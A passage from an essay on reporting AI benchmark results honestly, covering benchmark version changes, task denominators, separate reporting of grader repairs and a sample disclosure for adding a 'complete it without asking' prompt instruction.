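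The date of a changelog entry can matter as much as its content. Android Developers' *Changelog* records that Android Bench, a benchmark on Google's site for Android programmers, moved to a different testing framework on 8 July 2026, and added eight models and archived six others the same day. A reader who finds a score from June can tell from the log that it came from the earlier framework, and should check whether anyone has rerun that model before comparing it with the eight new ones.

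### Earlier models, denominators and two scores

Rerunning earlier models is expensive, but evaluators can't always estimate the new scores from the old ones. Cognition published results for eight models under both FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
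| **SWE-2** | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| **Grok 4.7** | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| **Kimi K3** | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Astra and SWE-2 were about three points apart on the old version and are nearly 19 apart on the new one. An evaluator who had run only Opus 5.5 and Astra on version 2.0 might have subtracted ten points from SWE-2's old score and predicted 40%, which would have been far too high. Version 2.0 is a harder test, with larger tasks and stricter criteria, so the lower scores don't mean that the old ones were wrong. Publishing the two columns together keeps readers from mistaking the lower scores for a decline in the models.

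METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) is a milder case. METR added tasks and moved to new testing software, then updated its estimates for many earlier models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, although the trend over time looked a little different. METR could make this comparison only because it had re-estimated the earlier models. If it had used version 1.1 only for new models, a change in the trend could have come from either the models or the test.

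If a model is no longer available, its old score should stay in the old version's column, and its entry in the new version's column should be left blank. An estimate would look tidier, but it could lead readers to make a false comparison.

Readers also need to know which tasks a percentage covers. When FrontierCode first appeared, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150, so "Opus 4.8's FrontierCode score" could mean any of these figures.

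When people repeat a percentage, they easily leave out what it is a percentage of. The Decoder's article on SWE-bench Verified says that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed, but that figure covered only the problems that OpenAI audited. Giving the counts, as in "82 of the 138 problems audited, from a total of 500", is clumsy but makes the result much harder to misquote.

Removing tasks calls for the same care, even when the tasks are sound. Terminal-Bench also describes dropping tasks that have become too easy. If every model passes the same 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and the owner removes them, a model that scored 70% now passes 50 of 80, or 62.5%. Giving both denominators shows that the model hasn't become worse.

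Dual reporting works best when each change has its own column. Xiao and Cai made two repairs to the LegalBench tax grader and reported the result after each. Keeping the decimal point raised Haiku 5.5's accepted answers from 8 to 87, and a separate rule for answers of zero raised them to 91. A reader who accepts the first repair but doubts the second can use the 87. Readers can't do this with Anthropic's CORE-Bench result because it combines the changes.

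AI developers seem to rarely publish scores for the same set of responses under two graders. Anthropic came close with its two sets of scores for the airline tasks of τ²-bench, but the corrected version changed the tasks as well as the grading. Rescoring stored responses would take less work than most other checks a developer can do.

### A disclosure for the "do not ask" instruction

A developer who adds the instruction can cover all seven tests in a few paragraphs. With the invented models A and B, the disclosure might read as follows:

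> We added one sentence to the prompt of ExampleBench 1.0: "Nobody can answer questions during this task, so complete it without asking." The published harness ends a run when the model asks a question and scores the run as zero. We use this benchmark to measure unattended work, and our product includes the same sentence by default in unattended jobs. We tried two wordings on separate practice tasks and chose this one before running the test. We then ran both models once on all 100 tasks with each prompt. Model A scored 54 with the published prompt and 66 with the amended one. Model B scored 62 with both. Only the scores from the published prompt are comparable with leaderboard results from that prompt. With the published prompt, model A asked questions on 28 tasks, 20 of which lacked information. With the amended prompt, it got 12 of the 28 right and 16 wrong, so its wrong results across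 the benchmark rose from 18 to 34. Neither score measures how well a model works with a user who can answer. We develop model A and gain from this change. A reviewer with no financial interest in either model read the transcripts of all 28 tasks and a random sample of both models' passes, and approved the change for unattended use only. We have published both prompts and all the transcripts, and have sent the proposed change to the benchmark's owner.
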